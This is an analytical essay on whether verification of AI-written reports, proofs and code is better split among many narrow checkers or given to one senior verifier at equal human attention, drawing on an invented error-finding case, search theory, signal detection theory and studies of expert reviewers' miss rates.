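# Splitting a verification task among many low-skill checkers or giving it to one senior verifier, at equal human attention

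## The two arrangements and the question between them

An organisation can arrange the verification of difficult work, such as a technical report, a mathematical proof or a change to a program's code, in two basic ways. It can give the whole piece to a senior verifier, one experienced person who checks everything and gives the verdict. Or it can divide the job into checks and spread them over many narrow checkers. A check is one question about the work that a person can answer with pass or fail, such as whether a percentage in the summary matches the table it came from. A narrow checker is someone without general expertise who has trained to do one kind of check.

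To compare the two arrangements themselves, one has to hold total human attention fixed. Twenty people who each work for a day will probably find more than one person who works for a day, but we learn little from that about how to organise them.

### Why expert checking time is short

AI systems now produce work faster than experienced people can check it, and the best measurement of the gap comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company's volume of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reads before they enter the product) was 3.1 times its level of early 2025. The pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review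 fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful reading seems to have barely changed, with reviewers approving the extra pull requests without it.

The company is unusual in that it paid for AI tools without limits, and He and colleagues treat the effects there as closer to an upper bound than an average. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no obvious damage, but this measure misses defects nobody has noticed yet.

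Faster writing does not make checking faster. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, attribute this to the checker's need to reconstruct the author's logic first. Before judging any line of a finished script, a checker has to work out what its writer came to understand while writing it. The time this takes is the reading-in time, and every new person who picks up the work has to spend it again. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe the result for office documents, where an AI tool produces a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and a subject expert then spends hours on it. They add that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes let things through.

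On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. Researchers said people could need years to validate them, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Only about 300 of the results came in a formal version that a computer can check. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that human attention is finite and inevitably can't keep up with so much material. Their paper is a polemic against the release, but its complaint about attention does not depend on its other objections.

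More senior verifiers would help, but they take a long time to train. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports an economic analysis by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people used to become good at checking. An organisation can presumably train someone to do one narrow check much sooner than it can train an expert, which is the practical appeal of splitting. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Much of the evidence on whether splitting works therefore comes from trades that have long checked human work, such as pharmacy and radiology, and it applies only partly to AI output.

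### An invented case: 12 errors and 600 minutes

Suppose an AI system has written a long safety report containing 12 errors, and an organisation has 600 person-minutes (ten hours) to find them. In one arrangement, a senior verifier spends all 600 minutes on the report. In the other, 20 narrow checkers spend 30 minutes each. The case and its numbers are invented, and nobody in the organisation knows how many errors there are.

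Nine of the errors are local errors, which a reader can see within one part of the report, such as a sum that does not add up or a source that does not support the sentence citing it. The other three are cross-part errors, which show only when someone compares distant parts. For example, chapter 2 might define a serious incident as one that injures somebody, while chapter 9 counts only incidents that put somebody in hospital, and neither chapter would look wrong on its own.

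The attention budget is 600 person-minutes, which covers all the time spent on the verification, including reading in, combining verdicts and settling disagreements. These overheads count because splitting the task adds to them. If each of the 20 checkers needs ten minutes to read in, that takes 200 of the 600 minutes, while a senior who reads in for a full hour still has 540 left. Time spent collating the 20 verdicts also comes out of the 600, so "30 minutes each" means less than 30 minutes of checking.

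"Twenty checkers" can also mean two different things. Partition gives each checker a different part of the work, so the report is split into twenty pieces and one person checks each piece slowly. Replication gives several checkers the same work. At the extreme, all twenty read the entire report quickly, in half an hour each. An organisation can mix the two, for example by splitting the report into ten pieces and assigning two people to each. Before overheads, every page gets the same number of person-minutes in all of these designs. The designs differ in who spends those minutes and how much of the rest of the report that person has seen.

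Partition and replication guard against different failures. With replication, another reader may catch an error that the first missed through a lapse of attention. This helps only if the readers do not share a blind spot, a kind of error that a person misses however long they look. With partition, nobody else looks for the errors a reader misses, but each person can go slowly and practise one thing. Evidence that a second radiologist finds tumours a colleague missed on the same X-ray supports replication, but it has no bearing on what would happen if each radiologist looked at half the image.

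### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

False acceptance means passing work that is wrong, and false rejection means failing work that is right. A fair comparison has to count both, since a team could catch all 12 errors by failing every page.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a claim that has to pass every one of a series of checks. When a task is split this way, each added check makes a false claim less likely to survive but gives a true claim one more chance to fail. If 20 checkers each wrongly fail sound work 2% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them will fail a sound report about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The organisation must then either reject good reports or pass the disputed ones up to a senior verifier (escalation), which also takes attention.

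How much each kind of mistake matters depends on the work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study AI-generated mathematical solutions, where valid ones are rare and throwing one away may lose a discovery. They therefore cap false rejection first and only then try to filter out as much invalid work as possible. Their formula for the expert's workload shows why filtering still matters. If one candidate in ten is valid, and a first filter removes half of the invalid ones without losing any valid one, an expert must read

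1 + (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 1) = 5.5

candidates for each valid one. For a safety report most organisations would set the priorities the other way round and put up with some false alarms to avoid passing a dangerous mistake.

### Three answers

Which arrangement finds more of the 12 errors? One answer, which might be called the budget view, is that both should find the same number on average, because a minute of attention is equally useful wherever an organisation uses it and each page gets equal minutes under either arrangement. On this view, only more total minutes would increase the expected number of errors found. A simple detection formula gives exactly this result under certain assumptions, and the dispute is about how often those assumptions hold.

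People who hold the whole-work view reply that twenty partial readings, even excellent ones, cannot replace the senior's grasp of the whole report. A person who remembers chapter 2 while reading chapter 9 can notice a conflict between them that nobody thought to ask about.

The narrow-role view is that well-designed roles can outperform the senior verifier. A checker who answers only one question has less to keep in mind and can practise until they miss few errors of that kind. The senior has to look for every kind of error at once, tires over the ten hours, and has blind spots for each kind.

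Some evidence from a language model supports the narrow-role view. Nie and colleagues had the same model judge whole solutions to research-level mathematical problems, then judge whether a specific, already named error was real and serious. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on named errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the model received the complete solution along with each named error. A person given the same job would have to read the whole proof for every question, which may not be possible in the 30 minutes each checker has. Something also had to find the candidate errors before the model could judge them.

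Zhang and colleagues work out when splitting a review works better than keeping it whole, at equal total effort. Each small check gets only a share of the effort, which by itself can only make the check less reliable. Splitting works better only if each small check is easier than the whole task by enough to outweigh this loss, and if requiring a claim to pass many checks does not reject too many true claims. In their example, a person must confirm the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), either by redoing the multiplication or by running five quick randomised tests. Each test, done correctly, exposes a wrong product at least half the time. For the same total effort, the guaranteed upper limit on the false acceptance rate is about 6.2% for the full multiplication and 3.3% for the five tests, against a target of 5%. The guaranteed rate of accepting correct products is slightly lower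 for the five tests, at 91% compared with 94%.

Those figures rest on assumed values for mental load, not human data, and the full multiplication meets the target too if its assumed load is halved. The example also favours splitting. Each randomised test covers the entire product, so no error can fall in a gap between tests. A safety report has no such test, and a checker who reads only pages 40 to 45 learns nothing about page 12. One reviewer runs all five tests, so the result concerns smaller checks and doesn't show what happens when different people do them.

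Human evidence on the narrowest kind of splitting is mixed. Ought (2020), a research organisation, showed each participant one step of a short argument about a film review and hid the review and the other steps. Even with so little context, the combined judgments still distinguished some valid arguments from invalid ones, while a baseline without the steps did no better than chance. But according to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the work, judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a related difficulty in automated fact-checking, where splitting a claim into pieces makes the checking easier to inspect, but aggressive splitting can remove the context that gave the pieces their meaning. Both findings favour the whole-work view, at least where the pieces are small and nobody restores the context.

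They do not show that a senior verifier with the whole report would do well. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, a University of Washington paper on checking long AI-written reports, warns against treating expert labels as unquestionable. The comparison depends heavily on how often the experts are wrong.

In the invented case, suppose the organisation divides the report by pages and the two halves of each cross-part error go to different people. The checkers can then find at most 9 of the 12 errors, however careful they are. If they find all nine, the senior has to find ten to beat them, which is hard for one person in one sitting. If they find six, a senior who finds five local errors and two cross-part ones beats them, and the two cross-part errors may well be the ones that change the report's conclusion.

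The ceiling of nine is not fixed, either. If one checker is given the question "does every chapter use the same definition of a serious incident?", an ordinary pass-or-fail check can catch an error that was invisible to all twenty. But somebody has to think of the question beforehand, and much of the disagreement between the whole-work and narrow-role views is about how many cross-part errors people can anticipate in this way.

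Even if the two arrangements performed equally well, the result would matter to an organisation that is short of seniors. The comparison gives a senior's minute and a narrow checker's minute equal weight, but senior time is scarcer in practice. If 20 trained people with half an hour each found as much as the expert does in ten hours, with no more false alarms, the expert could spend those ten hours on work that nobody else can check.

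## What one senior verifier delivers

To compare the two options fairly, we need to know how well the senior verifier performs. Organisations often don't measure this, because they use the senior's verdict to decide whether everyone else was right. Researchers have recently begun to measure it, either by testing experts on claims with known answers or by re-checking material that experts had approved, and the experts missed a lot in both cases.

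### Specialists tested on hidden errors

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to checking a long AI-written report. The researchers recruited PhD students who had each published at least one peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the field they would be checking. Each student proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote a report on each, and the student picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The students then checked about 40 claims per report against the published literature, knowing that the batch contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

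A quarter of the claims were tests with known answers. Most were seeded errors, which the researchers made by altering a real sentence from the report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. They based the alterations on mistakes AI systems had made in a pilot. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source did support. The final test set has 143 known-answer claims, 120 of them seeded errors and 23 sound.

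Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%. The paper doesn't split this figure into false acceptance and false rejection, but the counts imply that they missed between 28% and 47% of the 120 seeded errors. They missed 28% if they got all 23 sound claims wrong and caught 87 errors, and 47% if they got all 23 right and caught 64. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, so an organisation can't decide whether to trust a checker from accuracy alone.

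About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the specialists the known-answer claims and explained how they had made them. The specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers. They could apparently recognise the errors once somebody pointed them out, but had trouble finding them on their own. The language model that Nie and colleagues tested was similarly better at judging a named error than at judging a whole solution.

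Accuracy rose when the specialists reviewed their verdicts with help from AI agents that searched the literature on their own and returned a verdict with reasons. The agents were better in each round.

| Round | What the specialists had | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of total expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Their own research | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
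| 1 | A general-purpose agent's verdicts | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | A purpose-built agent's verdicts | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | The same agent on a stronger model | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

A breakdown that matches the first of these auditing rounds shows where the gain came from. In 40 cases the specialist was initially wrong and the agent was right, and the specialist switched to the correct answer in 32 of them. In 23 cases the specialist was initially right and the agent was wrong, and the specialist kept the right answer in 19. In the other 16 cases the specialist got wrong, the agent was wrong too, and the specialist corrected none of them. The agent helped by drawing attention to claims the specialist had misjudged, and errors remained where it made no useful objection.

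The later rounds also took about half as much time again as the first. No group of specialists spent that extra time re-checking without an agent, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the agents rather than from a second look.

The specialists differed from a senior verifier in two ways. First, they were still students. Huang and colleagues preferred students because faculty members in their pilot seemed less attuned to fine details, though this was only an impression. Second, their task was narrower. Although they had the full report in front of them, they judged sampled sentences one at a time and never had to say whether the report as a whole was sound. The result is therefore good evidence that experts miss many local errors in AI-written reports, but almost no evidence about cross-part errors.

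### Errors in question sets that experts had approved

AI developers test their models on sets of difficult questions that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Later audits of two well-known sets found errors in a large share of the questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects. The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields. Each question got one to three reviews in a first round, which mainly helped the question writers improve their questions, and then needed approval in a second round. The instructions gave an estimate of three to five minutes per question and did not require reviewers to check an answer if that would take more than five.

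In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several AI models attempted each question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Only 27% passed unchanged, but not all of the rest had wrong answers. The auditors also revised questions for ambiguous wording or faulty notation, and they deliberately left a question unsettled when its subject offered no reliable way to check it. A narrower audit by the research organisation FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers in about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

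Part of the explanation is that the reviewers received an unusually bad batch. A question reached them only if leading AI models had failed to answer it, and a wrong answer key makes that more likely because correct answers are then marked wrong. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 reached human review. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and the models failed all of them. The reviewers would then have received 3,500 questions with wrong keys, or 27% of their batch. The 5% is invented, but any filter in front of a senior verifier changes how many errors they face, and a quick plausibility check that works well enough when errors are rare can let too many through when they are common.

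The reviewers of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had a stricter job. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, expert mathematicians verified that each problem was correct, checked it for ambiguity and assessed its difficulty. Epoch then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 147 of the original 350.

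The two percentages may not describe the same problems, because the set grew over time, and Epoch may have counted smaller faults as errors in the update. But if 42% of the sampled problems had been faulty all along, the second reviewers noticed only about one faulty problem in eight. That would be a concern for anyone who uses a second expert to estimate what the first one missed, because a second expert who tends to miss the same errors will report too few.

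Neither audit gives a miss rate for the original reviewers, because nobody reports how many errors those reviewers caught before publication. Humanity's Last Exam mostly shows the effect of giving qualified people five minutes for a question that might need an hour. FrontierMath is stronger evidence against trusting experts, since its reviewers were supposed to verify correctness.

### What a senior does that a list of checks does not

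The main argument for a senior verifier is that one can catch errors nobody wrote a check for. These tests hardly cover such errors, so they don't show that narrow checkers would do better.

Some errors are omissions. A safety report might describe tests of an AI system in English and never mention any other language, although half the system's users write in Spanish. Every sentence could be true, and a checker assigned pages 40 to 45 would find nothing wrong there. To notice the gap, a reader has to know what such a report should contain. The defect classification that Zhai and colleagues use has a category for this kind of error, which covers questions missing a condition they need to have a single answer. As with cross-part errors, a narrow check can catch such a gap only if somebody thinks of the question beforehand.

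Comparing distant parts of a report is also hard to divide among checkers because there are so many pairs to compare. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs of sections (20 × 19 / 2). If a checker needed ten minutes per pair, covering all of them would take 1,900 minutes, more than three times the 600 in the invented case. A senior verifier relies on memory to pick out the few pairs worth comparing, which takes much less time but works only if they read the earlier sections carefully enough to remember them.

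A senior verifier can also change the plan midway. If they discover that one table came from an outdated dataset, they can spend the next hour checking everything else in the report that used the same data. A checker with a fixed question would fail the table and move on.

Some evidence suggests that a ready-made list is a poor substitute for this kind of judgement. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Everybody saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half of them also received a list, written by the same model, of things to look up to test its answer. The list did not help. Participants who had it scored 73% and the others 74%, and in the first wave those with the list did slightly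 but significantly worse. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the items would lead a layperson to anything useful, so the study tested mediocre lists. A list by somebody who knows where such answers usually go wrong might do much better.

Ten more people researched the same questions with neither the AI's answer nor the list. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Two others scored 50% and 58%, when guessing would give 50%. Ten people are too few to say much about the method. The spread still matters to an organisation that relies on one senior, because it gets that person's miss rate rather than the profession's average, whereas one bad checker among twenty does limited damage.

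### How a senior fails

The main result of the same study is that participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, including the answers that were wrong. Recchia and colleagues had told them beforehand that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Confidence rose even in the second wave, where each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, although a wrong answer can contain many true statements. Each participant did roughly 16 hours of research, and on average they scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer unread.

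This fits poorly with the budget view. Extra research made people justifiably more confident when the AI was right, but spending the same time on it when the AI was wrong made the mistake harder to correct.

The participants were not experts, so we can only infer whether a senior would behave the same way. A senior knows more that could contradict the report, but may well have seen fifty sound reports from the same AI system, and so have more reason than a freelancer to expect the next one to be sound. The specialists in *DeepFact* resisted wrong advice in 19 of those 23 cases, but they had committed to a verdict before they saw the agent's, so we can't tell whether that or their expertise made them resist.

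In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed half of them an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers before they questioned the AI. This group did better on questions where the AI's own answer was wrong, although overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a senior verifier could take the easy precaution of reading the strongest available case against a report's conclusion before starting on the report.

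Overload works differently, because it reduces how much checking goes into each verdict. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, the load per reviewer doubled, but a typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, and most of the extra changes went through without comment. The reviewers were presumably still as good at reading code but read a smaller share of it. An approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or thirty seconds, so a miss rate measured in a quiet month will be too low for a busy one.

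Huang and colleagues found that one difficult claim could take hours to resolve and that a report could contain hundreds of claims. Nobody can check every claim in such a report in ten hours, so a senior verifier who finishes in that time has chosen, perhaps without noticing, which claims to take on trust. This can be a sensible use of time if they choose well, but the organisation should know that they checked only some of the claims.

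Huang and colleagues also saw fatigue in their pilot. People concentrated well on the first several claims but less well as the session went on. They redesigned their software so that checkers could stop and resume without losing their place. But they did not measure the decline, and its size matters a great deal when comparing a senior verifier with narrow checkers, who each work for only half an hour.

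In the invented case, suppose the senior catches 80% of the local errors in whatever they read during the first two hours, and that this rate drops by ten percentage points in each later two-hour block, to 40% in the last. The average is 60%. If the nine local errors are spread evenly through the report, the senior finds 5.4 of them, while a senior who did not tire would find 7.2.

The senior could limit fatigue by reading for two hours a day over five days, so fatigue alone is not a reason to split the work among many people. If they need 15 minutes to get back into the report on each of the four later days, that takes an hour, a tenth of the attention budget. The organisation also waits most of a week for the verdict, and by the last day the senior may have forgotten the detail in chapter 2 that chapter 9 contradicts. A comparison of a senior in one ten-hour sitting with twenty rested checkers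 mostly measures the benefit of rest.

### Measuring a senior's error rates

An organisation can measure all this for its own seniors by planting errors in sound sentences, and the method in *DeepFact* is a good starting point. Planting an error takes much less work than judging an unknown sentence, because the person who plants it only has to confirm that the new version is wrong. Planted errors may also help to keep checkers alert, but here they are used only for measurement.

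1. Collect several reports of the kind the senior normally checks. Have somebody else plant errors in them, modelled on real mistakes from earlier reports, and include cross-part errors as well as local ones. This person also marks a number of passages that they have confirmed to be sound.
2. Spread the planted errors evenly through each report and keep them rare. Someone who meets a mistake on every page has a reason to keep looking that they would not have in ordinary work.
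3. Vary the order in which the senior reads the chapters from one report to the next. Otherwise a difficult final chapter will look like fatigue.
4. Let the senior work at their usual pace and under their usual load. They should note every objection and the time at which they start each chapter.
5. Divide the planted errors they missed by all the planted errors. This is the miss rate, and it should be worked out separately for local and cross-part errors.
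6. Divide the confirmed sound passages they objected to by all the confirmed sound passages. This is the false-alarm rate. Objections to other passages need a separate look before anyone counts them as false alarms, since a real report has real errors in it.
7. Compare the miss rate in the first third of the session with that in the last third.

The miss rate also gives a rough estimate of how many natural errors are left. If a senior who catches 60% of planted errors finds six natural ones in a report, the report probably contained about ten, so about four remain. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. If they are easier, which seems likely when someone invents them quickly, more than four remain.

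Small tests give misleadingly imprecise results. A senior who misses 4 of 12 planted errors has a measured miss rate of 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%, so the senior could be excellent or poor. With 40 missed out of 120, the interval narrows to roughly 25% to 42%. The decline over a session is even harder to measure because each third of the session contains only a third of the errors. Even with 40 errors in each third, a rise in the miss rate from 25% to 40% could easily be chance. Most organisations will have to pool results from many reports, and probably from several seniors, to measure how quickly performance falls.

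## When the total amount of attention decides the result

On the budget view, an organisation can divide 600 minutes of checking among any number of people and expect them to find the same number of errors. A short formula gives this result under assumptions that are easy to state, so we can drop them one at a time and see how much each one changes the number of errors found. But first the organisation has to decide what counts as a minute of attention.

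### What goes into the attention budget

Besides reading in, checking, combining verdicts and settling disputes, the budget has to cover two costs that are easier to overlook. One is cutting up the task, which means deciding who looks at what and writing down the questions. The other is a share of the training that people needed for this job. A senior who works alone spends nearly all the time reading in and checking, while a group of checkers has all of these costs. Here is how the 600 minutes might divide in the invented case:

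| Minutes spent on | Senior verifier | 20 narrow checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading in (six minutes each) | 6 | 120 |
| Cutting up the task | 0 | 30 |
| Combining verdicts | 0 | 20 |
| Settling disputes | 0 | 30 |
| Share of training | 0 | 40 |
| Checking | 594 | 360 |

We get 40 minutes of training per report by giving each checker a four-hour course and spreading the total of 4,800 minutes over 120 reports. If the organisation only ever verifies ten reports, training takes 480 minutes per report, which is more than the 400 left after the other overheads. So splitting suits organisations that check a lot of similar work.

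Counting zero training time for the senior is debatable, because that training took years. An organisation that already employs a senior can leave it out, since that time is spent whatever it decides about the next report. An organisation choosing whether to train more seniors or more checkers over the next five years should count the training of both. The 30 minutes for dividing the task may also be too low, because whoever does it has to understand the report well enough to divide it sensibly.

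An organisation could also hold something other than minutes equal, and this can reverse the result. If a senior costs four times as much per hour as a narrow checker, the same wage bill buys either 600 minutes of the senior's time or 2,400 minutes of narrow checking. If elapsed time is equal, 20 checkers working in parallel get through 600 minutes of checking in half an hour, while the senior has only 30 minutes. If senior time is equal, the senior working alone has perhaps an hour to check the report, because the split in the table uses about that much of a senior's time to divide the task and settle disputes.

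All three comparisons favour splitting the task, and each is reasonable for an organisation short of money, days or senior verifiers. But they mix the effect of dividing the work with the effect of doing more of it.

### The detection formula

Suppose that a reader has a small, constant chance per minute, λ, of noticing a particular error. Cut t minutes of reading into n short intervals. The chance of missing the error in one interval is 1 − λt/n, and the chance of missing it in all of them is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt), so the reader finds the error with probability

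1 − exp(−λt).

Now let one person read for t₁ minutes and another for t₂. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the error is

exp(−λt₁) × exp(−λt₂) = exp(−λ(t₁ + t₂)).

Only the sum of the minutes appears on the right, and the same happens with three people or twenty.

In the invented case, let λ be 0.005 per minute, so a reader takes 200 minutes on average to notice a given error. A senior who reads for the full 600 minutes misses exp(−3), or 5.0%, of the errors and finds 95.0%. If 20 people each read the whole report for 30 minutes, each has only a 13.9% chance of finding a given error, but the chance that all 20 miss it is 0.861²⁰, or 5.0%. Under partition, each checker reads only a twentieth of the report and so spends 20 times as long on each sentence. This raises λ to 0.1 per minute, so in 30 minutes each checker also finds 95.0% of the errors in their part, as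 long as those errors are visible within it.

The formula comes from search at sea. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked on it for the U.S. Navy in the 1940s, to find how likely an observer in a patrol aircraft was to spot a warship. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives it for an aircraft that flies a path of length L over an area A and sees everything within a strip of width W. If the path is cut into n pieces placed independently, each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so the chance that a motionless object lies in it is WL/(nA). The chance that every piece misses the object approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows, which gives a detection probability of 1 − exp(−WL/A) for the whole flight. The ratio WL/A, the area swept divided by the area to be searched, is called coverage. In checking, coverage corresponds to the exponent λt, so 600 minutes on the report amount to a coverage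 of 3.

At a coverage of 1, the aircraft has swept an area as large as the whole sea being searched, but it finds the object only 63% of the time because some of the independent pieces overlap and leave gaps elsewhere. An aircraft that flew in evenly spaced parallel lines and never missed anything within its strip would find the object every time. Likewise, one person who reads a report's pages in order wastes less time than 20 people who each start wherever they like.

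Searching in an orderly way helps less when a single look is unreliable. The Coast Guard's manual gives figures for parallel search lines at a coverage of 1. The search finds 75% of objects if a single pass detects an object within range half the time, and 68% if a pass detects it a quarter of the time, which is close to the 63% for a random search. In *DeepFact*, specialists checking AI-written reports missed over a quarter of the seeded errors, even though they were judging the sentences that contained them. For errors that hard to detect, the random-search formula is probably a fair approximation even for an orderly reader.

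### How well does search theory fit checking?

Washburn and Kress (2009) open the search chapter of *Combat Modeling* by warning that the word "search" implies very little on its own, because practically all intellectual activity can be thought of as a search for something. Unlike a lookout, who recognizes a life raft on seeing it, a checker can look straight at a wrong figure and understand the sentence around it without noticing the error.

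The assumption most likely to fail in checking is that separate looks are independent. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, describes separate glimpses in visual detection as essentially independent trials. That is plausible for someone scanning the sea, who may spot a wake on the tenth glimpse after missing it on the ninth. But a reader who has misunderstood a table will often misunderstand it again, so another hour with it may add very little.

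The rate also has to stay constant, because the exponential is the only curve for which the split never matters. If a person's chance of noticing a particular error falls during the session, through fatigue for example, 20 fresh readers are more likely to find it than one reader with the same total attention. If the chance rises because the person understands the report better with every chapter, the single reader is more likely to find it. Much of the disagreement between the three views is about this curve. People who favour narrow roles expect it to flatten early, and those who favour the whole work expect it to steepen.

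An organisation might try to settle this by recording how many seeded errors a senior has found after each hour. A falling hourly count can be mistaken for fatigue, because a senior finds the easy errors first. Suppose half the errors have a detection rate of 0.009 per minute and half a rate of 0.001, which keeps the average at 0.005. A senior who never tires finds 72% in 600 minutes, and the hourly count falls steadily as the easy errors run out. Twenty fresh people with 30 minutes each would also find 72%, because they have the same low detection rate on the hard errors.

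Differences between errors therefore do not contradict the budget view, although they lower the share of errors it predicts checkers will find. In the same example, each 30-minute reader finds about 13% of the errors. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed the readers were independent would predict that 20 of them together find 94%. They actually find 72% because they tend to miss the same errors, which is a form of dependence between checkers.

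### Judgements that stay uncertain

In the detection formula, one person noticing an error is enough to catch it. This suits errors that are obvious once pointed out, as most were to the specialists in *DeepFact*. In other checks, someone who compares a sentence with its source may conclude only that the source probably supports it, and several such judgments have to be combined.

Signal detection theory treats this case mathematically, as a judgement made on noisy evidence. A faulty sentence makes a worse impression on average than a sound one, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of the noise, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A checker with a d′ of 0 is guessing, while one with a d′ of 2 judges 84% of sentences correctly if half the sentences are faulty and the checker sets the cutoff midway between the averages.

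Sorkin, Hays and West (2001), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, give the best result a group can achieve. If the members' noise is independent and the group weights each member's impression properly, then

d′(group)² = d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ².

The squared d′ values add, as the minutes did in the detection formula. If every minute one person spends adds an equal and independent piece of evidence, their d′² grows in proportion to their time. It then makes no difference whether one person spends an hour on the sentence or five people spend 12 minutes each.

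If one person with an hour reaches a d′ of 2, they are right 84% of the time. If five people split that hour, each has 12 minutes, reaches a d′ of 2/√5, or about 0.89, and is right 67% of the time. The group matches the single person's 84% if its members report how strong their impressions are and these are added up. If they decide by a majority vote of pass or fail, the group is right about 80% of the time. A pass-or-fail verdict leaves out how strong the checker's impression was, so it loses a little accuracy whenever the answer is unclear.

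This comparison fixes everyone's time in advance, but a checker can also stop once they are sure. The sequential probability ratio test, for example, collects samples until the balance of evidence passes a set threshold, and it needs the fewest samples on average to choose between two hypotheses. Kimura and Moehlis (2012), in *Group Decision-Making Models for Sequential Tasks*, extend the test to groups and derive the error rate and the distribution of decision times for members who decide independently. They note that earlier work dealt almost exclusively with how accurate groups are and neglected how long they take.

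Even when total minutes are equal, the stopping rule favors the senior, who can settle an easy claim in two minutes and spend the time saved on a hard one. A narrow checker who finishes a part early can't use the rest of the half hour unless somebody reassigns them, which also takes attention.

### Reading-in time and slower checkers

Reading-in time is the simplest reason why total attention does not decide the result. If N people share T minutes and each needs r minutes to read in, T − Nr minutes remain for checking. With 600 minutes in total and six minutes of reading in per person, 20 checkers have 480 minutes left and find 90.9% of the errors, while one senior has 594 minutes left and finds 94.9%. The checkers therefore miss 9.1% of the errors, nearly twice the senior's 5.1%.

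The effect grows quickly as the material gets harder. The last column of the table below shows how fast the checkers would have to work, relative to the senior, to find as many errors.

| Reading-in time per person | 20 checkers find | Senior finds | Speed checkers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 95.0% | 1.00 |
| 6 minutes | 90.9% | 94.9% | 1.24 |
| 10 minutes | 86.5% | 94.8% | 1.48 |
| 15 minutes | 77.7% | 94.6% | 1.95 |
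| 20 minutes | 63.2% | 94.5% | 2.90 |

At 30 minutes the checkers have no time left to check. The full set of overheads from the first table leaves them 360 minutes, in which they find 83.5%, and they would have to work 1.65 times as fast as the senior to catch up.

A narrow checker who has practised one question for weeks might well answer it faster than a senior who meets it once a month. Splitting the task may also reduce the background reading each checker needs, since someone who only compares percentages with tables may not need to know what the report is about. An organisation that wants to split the task can therefore try to make checkers faster or choose checks that need little background reading. Zhang and colleagues give a similar condition for splitting a review.

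The checkers' rate could as easily be lower. If they each read for six minutes before they start checking, then work at 60% of the senior's rate because they know less about the subject, they find only 76.3% of the errors. To match the senior they would need 1,110 minutes in total, 1.85 times the senior's budget. The checkers therefore find more errors for the same money whenever a senior costs more than 1.85 times as much per minute, at least among errors that both can see. If the senior costs four times as much, the same money buys 2,400 checker minutes, and the checkers find 99.9%. If elapsed time is equal instead of total attention, the senior finds 11.3% of the errors in half an hour and the checkers find 76.3%. A senior working alone for an hour finds 23.7%.

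None of these rates comes from measurements of people checking AI output. The Coast Guard's manual lists training, fatigue, distraction, the size of the object and the weather among the factors that affect how well an observer searches. The Coast Guard has run experiments for two decades to estimate these effects. An organisation that checks reports would need figures for its own checkers and kinds of error.

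### Where the minutes should go

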